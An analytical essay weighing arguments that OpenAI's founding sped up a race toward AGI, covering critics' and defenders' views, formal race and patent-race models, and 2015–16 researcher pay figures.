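### Hoffman on the lead that DeepMind lost

Ben Hoffman made the race objection at length in 2017, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He considered two cases, depending on whether OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

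Hoffman argued that while DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could have stopped to check its work when it came close to something dangerous. If OpenAI was a credible competitor close behind, DeepMind would be less sure that it had time to stop. Each laboratory trusts itself more than the other, so if one fears that the other will release something dangerous first, it skips some safety work to get there sooner. The other notices and hurries too. This can happen even if neither is reckless or greedy. Hoffman concluded that however dangerous DeepMind was without a competitor, having one made it more dangerous, and that OpenAI's publications would help create further competitors.

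Hoffman thought it more likely that the research was not relevant. In that case, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from work on alignment. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making foundation, had just made its largest grant ever, $30 million, to OpenAI in return for a board seat for the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to four safety organisations combined. Hoffman thought Karnofsky's time mattered too, since he would spend part of it trying to be a good influence on OpenAI.

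OpenAI's methods turned out to matter a great deal for building more capable AI, which Hoffman had thought the less likely outcome, although it remains open whether they lead to superintelligence. The race argument is therefore the part of his post worth testing. It depends on DeepMind having been willing and able to use its lead for safety. Hassabis may have planned to do so, but Google owned the company, and Hoffman offered no evidence of what Google would have allowed. The claim that a competitor can only make DeepMind more dangerous also assumes that the danger comes from haste. A competitor could make DeepMind hurry but also make it harder for Google to misuse AGI.

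Developers have the strongest incentive to hurry when the winner takes everything. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that whoever develops AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He thought the resulting struggle itself threatened humanity. If he is right about the advantage, though, it is also the best reason to fear leaving Google without a rival.

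Hoffman also wrote that he had found nobody in the AI risk community willing to defend OpenAI "as conceived" as their own opinion, but he had asked only people he knew. Several people concerned about safety, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, attended a dinner in 2015 about starting the laboratory. All three later worked there, so they presumably saw some merit in it.

### Yudkowsky on the cooperation before OpenAI

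Eliezer Yudkowsky, who according to TIME (2023) founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forum LessWrong, made the harshest version of the claim on Twitter in 2021. In a thread about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before the launch, and he considered the launch far more important than anything else the people behind it had done.

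There is some evidence of friendly relations. Hassabis wrote warmly in his letter and asked for a discussion. Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher at the time, called the founders' letters about the company "absolute rubbish" when they were published, and said DeepMind had opened its laboratories to the founders. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reports that he accused Musk and OpenAI's leaders of abusing that openness. De Freitas was defending his former employer, but his account is consistent with Yudkowsky's.

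Friendly relations are far from an agreement to go slowly. A LessWrong reader who asked which cooperation OpenAI had supposedly destroyed, and whether it had stopped safety researchers from talking to one another, was told that OpenAI had raised the general level of racing. Nobody named a promise that DeepMind or anyone else had made before December 2015 and then dropped. The letters also show that in May 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first, so distrust came before OpenAI and was part of the reason for founding it. Another reader doubted that cooperation had good prospects between 2015 and 2021 even without OpenAI, because people were losing trust in large, centralised online platforms.

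A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. One laboratory with a clear lead and leaders who worried about safety was a better starting point for cooperation than two that distrusted each other. This advantage mattered only to the extent that cooperation was likely, and there is little evidence that it was. More evidence may exist that isn't public. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to DeepMind in 2019 wrote in the 2021 debate that people with inside experience and a bad impression of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say publicly.

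### Three ways OpenAI could have sped things up

In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's tweet, one commenter gave the vague charge of racing some content by naming three mechanisms:

- OpenAI strengthened a norm that developers should publish their research and even their models, which puts pressure on any laboratory that later wants to be cautious.
- There were now two world-leading AGI laboratories, and it is much harder to coordinate two than one.
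- OpenAI made public the technology behind GPT and the "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power. This encouraged new developers and investors to enter.

The commenter added that rival laboratories and knowledge of scaling would probably have appeared eventually, but that OpenAI made them appear sooner. The commenter attributed the harm to the founding of a second laboratory, whoever ran it, and thought it would have been about as bad if DeepMind had been founded second.

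The publishing norm is the least convincing of the three. Deep learning researchers at Google, Facebook and universities were already publishing heavily, as Karpathy's count of conference papers shows, and OpenAI soon became more secretive. One reader who favoured open models complained that OpenAI now released only marketing. The commenter thought the damage was already done, because more people believed in open AI than otherwise would.

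Another reader argued that openness slows a race. A laboratory that knows its rivals will publish can pause to work on safety without fearing that it will fall more than a few weeks or months behind. He compared this to arms control treaties, which depend on each side being able to check on the other. The commenter replied that the leading laboratories could share information only with one another when AGI was near, which would avoid creating more contenders. The reader answered that trust takes years to build, so the sharing had to start early. Neither could point to a laboratory that had slowed down because a rival published, or sped up because a rival didn't.

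The claim about two laboratories is true almost by definition, but its importance depends on how long DeepMind would otherwise have remained the only leading laboratory. If a comparable rival would have appeared in 2017 anyway, OpenAI made coordination harder for two years, at a time when AGI was far off and there was little to coordinate.

OpenAI's influence is easiest to check in what it contributed to knowledge about scaling. Papers, models and other companies' projects have dates, which researchers can use to judge who else was close to the same result and how quickly competitors acted on it. If OpenAI brought AGI forward by a measurable amount, it probably did so through this knowledge.

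### Whether a race was coming anyway

The most common reply to these criticisms is that OpenAI only joined a race that was already under way. One participant in the 2021 debate had long assumed that the race was out of control and that nobody knew who all the competitors were. Someone else thought that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was much better than he had expected ten years earlier, when AGI seemed likely to come out of finance or a purely commercial company.

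Alexander's 2015 post unexpectedly supports this reply. After talking to people in the field, he had the impression of "a competition that was heating up", in which several teams were rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. He guessed that OpenAI was an act of desperation, an attempt by careful people to get ahead so that some safety work could happen at all. He wrote this less than a week after OpenAI launched, too soon for it to have caused much of the rush.

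In 2023 he seemed to take a different view, writing on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, that an AI race was the one thing everyone had been trying to avoid in the early 2010s. Readers asked who "everyone" was, since it can't have included every company doing AI research. The two statements are compatible if the attempt to avoid a race had already failed by late 2015. In that case, something other than OpenAI caused the failure, perhaps Google's purchase of DeepMind or the competition for researchers that followed.

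Critics can reply with the view of a contributor to *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, who was reasonably confident that no major organisation outside those three laboratories had a solid plan for reaching AGI. If they closed, he expected the idea of AGI to fade, as good startup ideas do when nobody takes them up. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would probably not have existed either, since former OpenAI staff founded it. So if he was right, Google, which owns DeepMind, would have had little competition in pursuing AGI.

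What large companies were doing before OpenAI had shown them any results, especially Google's research on language models, is better evidence than Musk's founding of xAI in 2023, because critics would say OpenAI's success prompted it. It also matters where Altman, Sutskever and Musk would have gone without OpenAI. All of them wanted to build AGI or keep it from Google, and they are unlikely to have lost interest.

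### Early release, the overhang and the time lost

OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond", published in early 2023, argued that releasing AI early and in gradual steps would give society time to adapt and avoid an overhang, a stock of unused hardware or known methods that lets capability jump suddenly once someone exploits it. Alexander responded that year in an essay on Astral Codex Ten, weighing this defence against the time before AGI that early release uses up. He compared the statement to one from ExxonMobil on climate change, a comparison that some readers thought unfair. Others replied that OpenAI's competitors would not slow down even if OpenAI did.

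Whether there is an overhang and how much time society has to adapt are separate questions. Suppose that the computing power available for AI doubles every year, whatever laboratories do. If everyone holds back for four years and one laboratory then uses all of it, the computing power behind the best system jumps by a factor of 16 at once. If laboratories keep up, it doubles once a year instead. This is the best case for OpenAI. But suppose that impressive releases lead companies to buy more chips, so that computing power quadruples every year. There is still no overhang, but the factor of 16 arrives after two years instead of four, which leaves society much less time to adapt.

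The defence therefore depends on whether AI releases affect the supply of chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. This may be far too high, but even a hundredfold increase would mean that capacity had much more than doubled every year. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the growth, but it fits badly with the idea that hardware accumulates at its own pace whether or not laboratories use it.

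A LessWrong reader gave a version of the defence that applies better to the founding. OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind. If scaling up a language model is enough to reach AGI, it was better for the poorer laboratory to discover this, because a richer one could have gone from discovery to AGI with less warning. This argument is somewhat persuasive for GPT-3 in 2020, but less so after Microsoft's money narrowed the gap.

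Early release can bring AGI closer and still lengthen the time to adapt, which is the interval between the public first noticing powerful AI and the arrival of AGI. In an example with invented dates, the public without OpenAI would have met an impressive chatbot in 2025 and AGI would come in 2032, leaving seven years. With OpenAI, the chatbot comes in 2022 and AGI in 2030, leaving eight. The public gains a year, but researchers who were already working on alignment in 2022 have two fewer years before AGI, though what they learn from studying the earlier models might make up for that.

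Some of the gain also goes to governments and companies that want to join in. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a reader cited Zhu Song-Chun, a Peking University professor who had said that China must go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. The reader thought that ChatGPT had made a compelling case for investing heavily in AI, and concluded that, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the race. But the counterfactuals matter here, because Beijing had announced large AI plans by July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT.

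This defence applies to decisions OpenAI made after it had bet on scale, not to its founding in 2015. The founders can't have meant to use up an overhang of computing power, because even in early 2016 Sutskever thought that ideas mattered more.

### Critch's defence and the safety researchers

Andrew Critch defended OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), though he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20% and had signed the open letter that spring calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He thought OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction on balance, mainly by releasing products that were useful but visibly fallible, so that people could discuss AI in concrete terms. He also thought its public testimony, especially to Congress, had made things better than they would have been without the company. OpenAI's products and statements made it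 an easy target for criticism, and he worried that if candid companies attracted the most blame, others would learn to say less.

Critch did not deny that OpenAI had sped up AI, so his argument has to be weighed against the lost time. He also wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large AI models at all, and he hoped the world would "buy back" OpenAI from it. But OpenAI had chosen Microsoft as its partner, and a full account of OpenAI's effects should include that choice, even though it came in 2019, four years after the founding.

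His own estimates also fit poorly with the case for several laboratories. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15% to 25%, but the chance from the interactions of many AIs, each obedient to its owner, at about 50%. This weakens the founders' hope that many comparable AIs would keep one another in check. It isn't an argument against OpenAI in particular, because one company selling to everybody could also produce a world of many obedient AIs.

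Defenders also point out that OpenAI employed some of the best alignment researchers. Even Hoffman praised Christiano, his former housemate, and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Christiano and Amodei wrote with others. The commenter who named the three mechanisms replied that these people could probably have got jobs at DeepMind. That may be true, and at least one OpenAI employee moved there. But another LessWrong contributor thought OpenAI gave Christiano, Olah and others more support and more engineers than they would otherwise have had. By 2021 most of the best-known researchers had left, so whatever OpenAI added to safety research by employing them was limited to a few years. Some of them founded Anthropic, which added both safety research and another competitor to the field.

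### The critics' case in premises

Because OpenAI did become less open, the publication objection now matters mostly as one way in which it may have helped its competitors (premise 4). The rest of the critics' case comes to this:

1. In 2015 DeepMind had a lead long enough to let it slow down for safety. This is a matter of fact. Google's advantage in researchers and money is well documented, but its length in months is not.
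2. DeepMind would have used the lead that way, and Google would have let it. Evidence can test this only indirectly, from how Google treated its own powerful models and how independent DeepMind was.
3. Without OpenAI, no comparable rival would have appeared for years. This is partly testable, because other companies' projects and hiring before 2020 are on record.
4. OpenAI brought important capabilities forward, through its own models and by showing others what worked. This is testable by comparing dates.
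5. Competitors cut time or safety work in response to OpenAI. This is testable from release decisions, company rules and internal documents.
6. The lost time was worth more than what people learned from early release. Evidence bears on this, but the answer depends heavily on how suddenly the most dangerous capabilities arrive, which nobody can observe yet.
7. Losing control of AI is a greater danger than one company controlling it. This is a judgement about values and about probabilities that no existing evidence can settle.

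## What formal models of a race predict

Several of the critics' premises are about how a developer responds to a rival. A mathematical model can show what someone has to assume to reach the critics' conclusion or the defenders', though it can't show how DeepMind would have behaved alone. Models of AI races are mostly about whether an extra competitor makes developers cut safety work. Patent-race models, which economists developed mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, are about how much sooner an invention arrives when another firm starts looking for it, and they don't include the possibility that a firm causes a disaster.

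### Trading safety for speed

The model closest to the critics' argument is two years older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has an ability *c* at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
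- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

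If µ is small, the teams have similar abilities and any of them can win by dropping precautions. If µ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, a level of safety from which no team gains by changing its own level alone. In the first case, nobody knows any team's ability, even their own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also causes a disaster slightly more often in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway, and so loses ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if µ is at least *en*. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). With µ and *e*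 both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 67% for three.

The formula doesn't apply to a single team, which has nobody to beat. A lone team scores *s*, so it chooses total safety and the risk is zero. The model thus assumes, without evidence, the critics' premise that DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful. A real laboratory without rivals may still hurry, for example because its owner wants a return on the investment.

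### Why knowing more can make things worse

If each team knows only its own ability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) when µ is below *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above *k*.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, the best team always wins, and its safety is *s* = Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*, and is higher by (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above *e*.

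The table shows what these formulas give for two and three teams at an enmity of 0.5, rounded to whole percentages.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 56% | 63% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

An extra team usually raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the winner is weak. At this level of enmity, a third team makes the outcome safer once µ, the importance of ability, is above about 2.7.

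The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, because cutting corners then improves a team's average odds only slightly. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to reduce its precautions to stay ahead. However, it can be safer for every team to know all the abilities than for each to know only its own, as the table shows at µ = 1. Armstrong and colleagues also note this exception, so their summary that danger rises the more teams know is too simple.

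Hoffman's argument about DeepMind corresponds to the case in which all teams know each other's ability and the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A newcomer then makes no difference unless it ends up first or second. If OpenAI was as hopelessly behind as Musk thought, and DeepMind knew it, OpenAI's founding barely affected DeepMind's caution, but OpenAI also wasn't much of a counterweight. A rival close enough to restrain Google is also close enough to make it hurry, so OpenAI's defenders can't easily claim that it mattered for control of AGI but was irrelevant to the race.

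In every version of the model, lowering enmity reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. The founders' premise that sole control by Google was the worst possible outcome amounts to an enmity of 1 or more. Brockman's remark in 2018 that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies implies a lower figure. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging teams. OpenAI's founders promised to share discoveries, but they also set up a separate team.

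### How entry brings an invention forward

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a patent race in which *n* identical firms each pay a sum *x* at the start. The payment determines the firm's hazard rate *h*(*x*), its chance per year of succeeding, given that nobody has succeeded yet. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Because the firms work independently, their hazard rates add up to *n* × *h*(*x*), and the expected time until the invention is 1/(*n* × *h*(*x*)).

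A new firm adds its own hazard rate but also changes what the others spend. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as more of them enter, because it is less likely to win the prize. As long as firms react only mildly to one another's spending, these cuts never fully offset the newcomer's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone firm has a hazard rate of 5% a year, so it expects to take 20 years. A second firm enters, and both settle at 4%. Their combined rate is 8%, which shortens the expected wait to 12.5 years.

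*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption and finds that each firm spends more, instead of less, when others enter. Its firms pay most of their costs as they go, until one succeeds. A rival therefore lowers a firm's expected costs as well as its chance of winning, because every firm stops paying once there is a winner. If both firms in the example went up to 6%, the total would be 12% and the expected wait for success a little over 8 years. This version fits OpenAI better, since a laboratory pays salaries and computing bills year by year and can stop, although a large data centre is more like Loury's payment at the start.

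In both models, entry brings the invention forward, and economists disagree only about whether it makes each firm try harder. Loury also found that firms spend more than is best for them as a group, because each ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances. This wastes only money, but too much effort would be a far more serious problem if inventing something too early could also kill people.

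### What an established company has to lose

The firms in these models are identical and none has an existing business to protect, whereas Google had one in 2015. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reviews two theories about established companies, one of which Gilbert and Newbery published in 1982.

In an invented example, an established company earns 10 a year from an old product. An improved product would raise this to 12 if the company keeps the market to itself. If a newcomer patents the improvement, the company will earn 5 and the newcomer 4. Without a competing newcomer, the company gains only 2 by innovating, because the new product mostly replaces profits it already has. With one, the patent is worth 7 to the company (12 instead of 5) and only 4 to the newcomer. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, whoever spends the most is sure to get the patent, so the established company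 outspends the newcomer and keeps its monopoly.

Reinganum's 1983 model makes discovery uncertain, so nobody can simply buy the patent. She found that the established company invests less than its challenger if the invention is "drastic", meaning that the old product no longer limits what the inventor can charge. To adapt the example, suppose that the old product earns 10, but becomes worthless once someone has the new one, which earns 30. The newcomer gains 30 by succeeding. The established company also gains 30 if it would otherwise lose to the newcomer, but only 20 if nobody else would have succeeded. Because it can't be sure that the newcomer will succeed, it has less reason to invest than the newcomer does. *Research and Development with a Generalized Hazard Function* also treats discovery as uncertain and concludes that current industry leaders tend to invest at a lower rate.

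AGI would surely be drastic, so the theory suggests that Google without a rival would have gone more slowly than a newcomer with nothing to lose, and that a credible newcomer would give Google a reason to speed up. This supports the critics. It also fits the report Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to his recruits. But the theory concerns a company that feels safe, and Google may not have felt safe in 2015, when Facebook was also building up AI research. If Google already feared Facebook, adding OpenAI would have had less effect.

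### New researchers or the same ones

In Loury's model, new firms bring their own money and staff, but OpenAI hired its research director from Google. The following example, with all numbers invented, shows how much this difference matters.

If Google's laboratories had a 5% chance per year of reaching AGI, they would take 20 years on average. Adding an equally good laboratory, with entirely new people and money, would raise the total chance to about 10% a year and cut the average to about 10 years.

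Suppose instead that the second laboratory takes half of Google's researchers and resources, so the total stays the same. Assume that a laboratory's chance of success grows with its staff to the power of 0.7, so doubling the staff multiplies the chance by about 1.6. Each laboratory then has a chance of about 3.1% a year. Together they have a chance of 6.2% a year, and AGI takes about 16 years on average. The second laboratory therefore brings AGI forward by about four years, compared with ten if it adds people and money.

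Even the four years depend on the assumption that two half-sized laboratories try different things. With a power of 1, splitting the staff changes nothing. With a power of 1.2, which makes large teams disproportionately productive, the total falls to about 4.4% and AGI takes 23 years. Loury's model allows for such returns at small scale. They are plausible for AI too, because the largest experiments need a lot of computing power in one place, and Sutskever thought by 2017 that these experiments produced most of the progress.

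The assumption of equal halves also exaggerates OpenAI's size. If the second laboratory has a fifth of Google's original staff, AGI takes about 15 years when those staff are new to the field and 17 when they come from Google. But the formula gives the second laboratory nearly a third of Google's original chance of success, which seems too high given how far behind OpenAI was in 2015. A higher exponent would make its contribution smaller.

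Even if OpenAI recruited only people already working in AI, the field grows if Google replaces those it loses or if higher salaries draw physicists and students into AI. The figures on pay, staff and money are needed to tell whether this happened.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If those resources would otherwise have gone to more safety work, OpenAI could have sped up AI without adding any researchers to the field.

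### What publishing does to the race

*The Timing of Innovation*, a survey by Reinganum (1989), explains that patent-race models usually assume that the winner takes everything and that rivals don't learn from each other. But OpenAI published research, which rivals could learn from. Bostrom examined the effects of publishing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

Bostrom expected publication to speed up the use of existing methods right away, though only slightly, because so much was already public. Over the following years, the effect depends on who becomes more open. A rule that forces every company to publish could slow AI down, because companies invest less in ideas they can't profit from. If a single laboratory publishes for altruistic reasons, the others keep most of their incentive to invest, and Bostrom thought this would probably speed up progress, especially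 if the work was theoretical or improved general methods. OpenAI in 2015 was close to this case. Bostrom mentioned one possible exception, an economic model by Saint-Paul in which charitable research can displace more commercial research than it adds.

Over the long run, Bostrom cared less about speed than about how close the competitors are. He doubted that a little more openness would change the arrival date much. But if everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are near the front. He gave the example of a safety method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A leader could add it without losing the lead if it were a year ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. A leader would also need a large enough advantage to use a safe version of an AI that runs a hundred times slower than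 the unsafe one.

Bostrom quoted Musk on the founders' main point, that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, and he agreed with it. But he thought it would be harder to reach agreement on anything, including how to handle new weapons, in a world with several AI powers. On balance, he judged the political effects of openness negative for human survival. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs that different companies build from the same published design may all have the same flaw, and if variety did help, one developer could build a varied set of AIs.

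He discussed a plan very similar to Sutskever's, which was to publish at first and close later. Such a plan has an advantage, because whatever a laboratory publishes many years before AGI will probably have spread anyway by the time it matters. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing AGI, and sharing was supposed to protect against a monopoly. A binding promise to share it would be more useful. It would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, since developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to rush.

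Gan is more favourable to openness. In his model, several laboratories divide their computing power between research and customers, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. If every laboratory published every finding immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full extra danger from its own research.

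Gan and Bostrom disagree because they assume different kinds of openness. Gan's result requires a fixed set of laboratories that publish everything immediately and don't change their safety effort. Bostrom was worried about outsiders who could join the race only because others had published. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave things out, and also reach foreign rivals. OpenAI's openness was incomplete in this way even in its early years, so Bostrom's analysis fits it better.

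### Several laboratories in the final stretch

Gan's main result is that three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, whereas under a common rule they would take 69 months. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder, because each keeps the benefit of arriving early but considers only its own share of the danger.

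Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how much danger a common rule could remove if the scenario were true, and its numbers are not forecasts. In 2015 the final stretch was still far off, so the model is relevant to the founding only if OpenAI increased the number of laboratories that will compete in it.

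*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate. In one pattern of behaviour, the firm behind always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what society can handle safely and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. So the existence of a competitor doesn't in itself stop the leader from pausing. Gan, Fudenberg and Koh found in a model of this kind that firms can go on racing forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

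Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. In their model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot change it. Firms that can respond to each other over several years need to see what the other is doing to tell whether it has slowed down. Firms make a long series of decisions between 2015 and AGI, so secrecy probably did more harm than the model implies.

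### One owner or an accident

Defenders of OpenAI would object that most of these models count only disasters. They leave out the harm to everyone else if one company wins safely and then rules badly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing countries, includes part of this harm. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe, while one that pauses has no such risk.

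Suppose that the two countries are equally strong and that a catastrophe is worth 0. If both pause, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. A country that races alone can expect at most 0.85, even if racing makes it certain to win, so it has no reason to race unless *W* is above 0.3. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship, so in effect they believed that *W* was close to 1. A higher *W* strengthens the case for a counterweight, but it also gives each side more reason to race. Someone who thinks that several companies will share AGI's benefits therefore has less reason either to fear OpenAI's founding or to want it.

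The two dangers can be combined using a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which gives the chance that safety research has succeeded after τ years as 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. If AGI arrives at random with a total hazard rate *H*, the chance that safety is ready first is λ/(λ + *H*). With an invented λ of 10% a year and Google alone giving an *H* of 5%, that chance is 67%. A second laboratory lowers it to 62% if it only takes staff from Google, and to 50% if it brings in new people and money.

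The case most favorable to OpenAI's defenders assumes that a second laboratory completely removes the danger of Google misusing AGI, and that misuse is as bad as an accident. The founding is then worthwhile if Google's chance of misusing a safe AGI was above 25%, assuming OpenAI brought new staff into the field, or above about 7%, assuming it only moved existing staff. A defender who believes that OpenAI only rearranged existing talent can therefore justify the founding with a modest distrust of Google, while one who believes that it greatly enlarged the field needs to distrust Google much more.

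The calculation leaves out possible harms and a possible benefit of founding OpenAI. The harms are any safety precautions that laboratories skip because they are racing, and the chance that OpenAI itself misuses AGI, which worried Sutskever and Brockman in 2017. The calculation also keeps λ fixed, a simplification that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lists among its limitations. OpenAI may have raised λ by employing alignment researchers and giving outsiders models to study, but in the case of new staff it would have had to double λ to cancel out the harm.

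### How well the assumptions fit 2015

In most of the models, a single winner takes all or most of the prize. OpenAI's founders believed AGI would work this way, so the assumption helps explain their behaviour, but it describes the years after 2015 badly. Several companies now sell similar language models, and each can use the revenue to train its next one. Gilbert notes that when no firm can keep an invention exclusive, having more competitors usually weakens each firm's incentive to invest. By this reasoning, many laboratories with similar products might eventually spend less on each new model. For now, investors seem to be betting that a large prize is still to come.

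A firm in Loury's model knows what it is trying to invent and how its spending affects its chances. Neither was true of AGI when OpenAI began, and even Musk and Sutskever disagreed about how close it was. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route led to it, so in effect they didn't know their own ability. Their model predicts the least danger in that case, and an extra team adds none as long as ability matters enough.

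DeepMind had a lead of several years in staff and experience. The models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde cannot represent this lead, because a firm's chance of success in them depends only on its current spending. Doraszelski (2003) attributes this to their use of an exponential distribution for the date of success, which makes past research irrelevant. In these models, a laboratory that has failed for ten years is as likely to succeed in the next year as it was in its first, if its spending is the same.

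If experience counts, a newcomer's effect depends on how far behind it starts. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny head start can keep a follower out if both firms would lose money by racing to the end. On this theory, OpenAI should not have entered and DeepMind could have ignored it, but the condition doesn't hold for OpenAI because its donors weren't seeking a profit. Doraszelski's simulations include both experience and uncertain discovery. In some of them, the follower spends more than the leader to catch up, while the leader eases off and relies on what it already knows. That would make a late, ambitious entrant like OpenAI more important than its size in 2015 suggested.

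**Nobody learns from a rival's success.** This assumption probably fits AI worst. When one laboratory shows that a method works, the others learn that it is possible and roughly how to do it, even if they can't see the code. They may then speed up after losing a round, instead of giving up as the loser of a patent race does. An entrant with a small chance of reaching AGI itself could still bring the date forward a good deal by settling a question that richer laboratories were unsure about.

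## Pay, staff, money and computing power: the figures

In the patent-race models, a new laboratory raises the combined hazard rate a great deal if it brings new people and money into the field, and much less if it takes them from existing laboratories. In its first three years, OpenAI mostly took them from existing laboratories. It hired people Google and Facebook also wanted, and ran their experiments with a small fraction of the computing power Google had. It could still have sped up the field in those years by making its rivals spend more or by publishing research that they could use on a larger scale.

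### The hiring contest

In November 2015 Brockman was offering recruits $175,000 a year and a small stake in the startups that Y Combinator backed, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk about DeepMind's "massive counteroffers" and said its staff had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main conference. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI gave each member of the founding team an extra $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

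The contest pushed up OpenAI's own salaries within a day. Its effect on DeepMind's salaries is less clear, because nobody in the published letters gives the size of the counteroffers or confirms that DeepMind made them.

On 21 February 2016 Brockman asked Musk for guidance on pay and passed on what he knew of the market:

- OpenAI: $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock for the founding team. New recruits got $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000 that depended on their performance.
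- DeepMind: $250,000 in total for "John", presumably John Schulman of the founding team, who thought he could easily get $300,000.
- Google Brain: $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares each year for Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman was trying to hire.
- Facebook: $800,000 a year for Andrew Tulloch, another candidate, and a spoken offer of about $1.25 million to "Wojciech", presumably the founding researcher Wojciech Zaremba.
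- Apple: $550,000 in cash. Brockman thought the company was "a bit desperate".

Much of this is hearsay, and Brockman was asking whether to pay more. But if the figures are roughly right, OpenAI was not the company driving up pay. Its standard offer was less than half of what Tulloch already earned, and even the founding team's terms, which it meant to give Goodfellow, were worth less than his pay at Google. Facebook's offer to Zaremba was about five times DeepMind's offer to Schulman. Even without OpenAI, DeepMind would have had to worry about Facebook, Apple and Google's own American laboratory. Musk told Brockman to raise the offers, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

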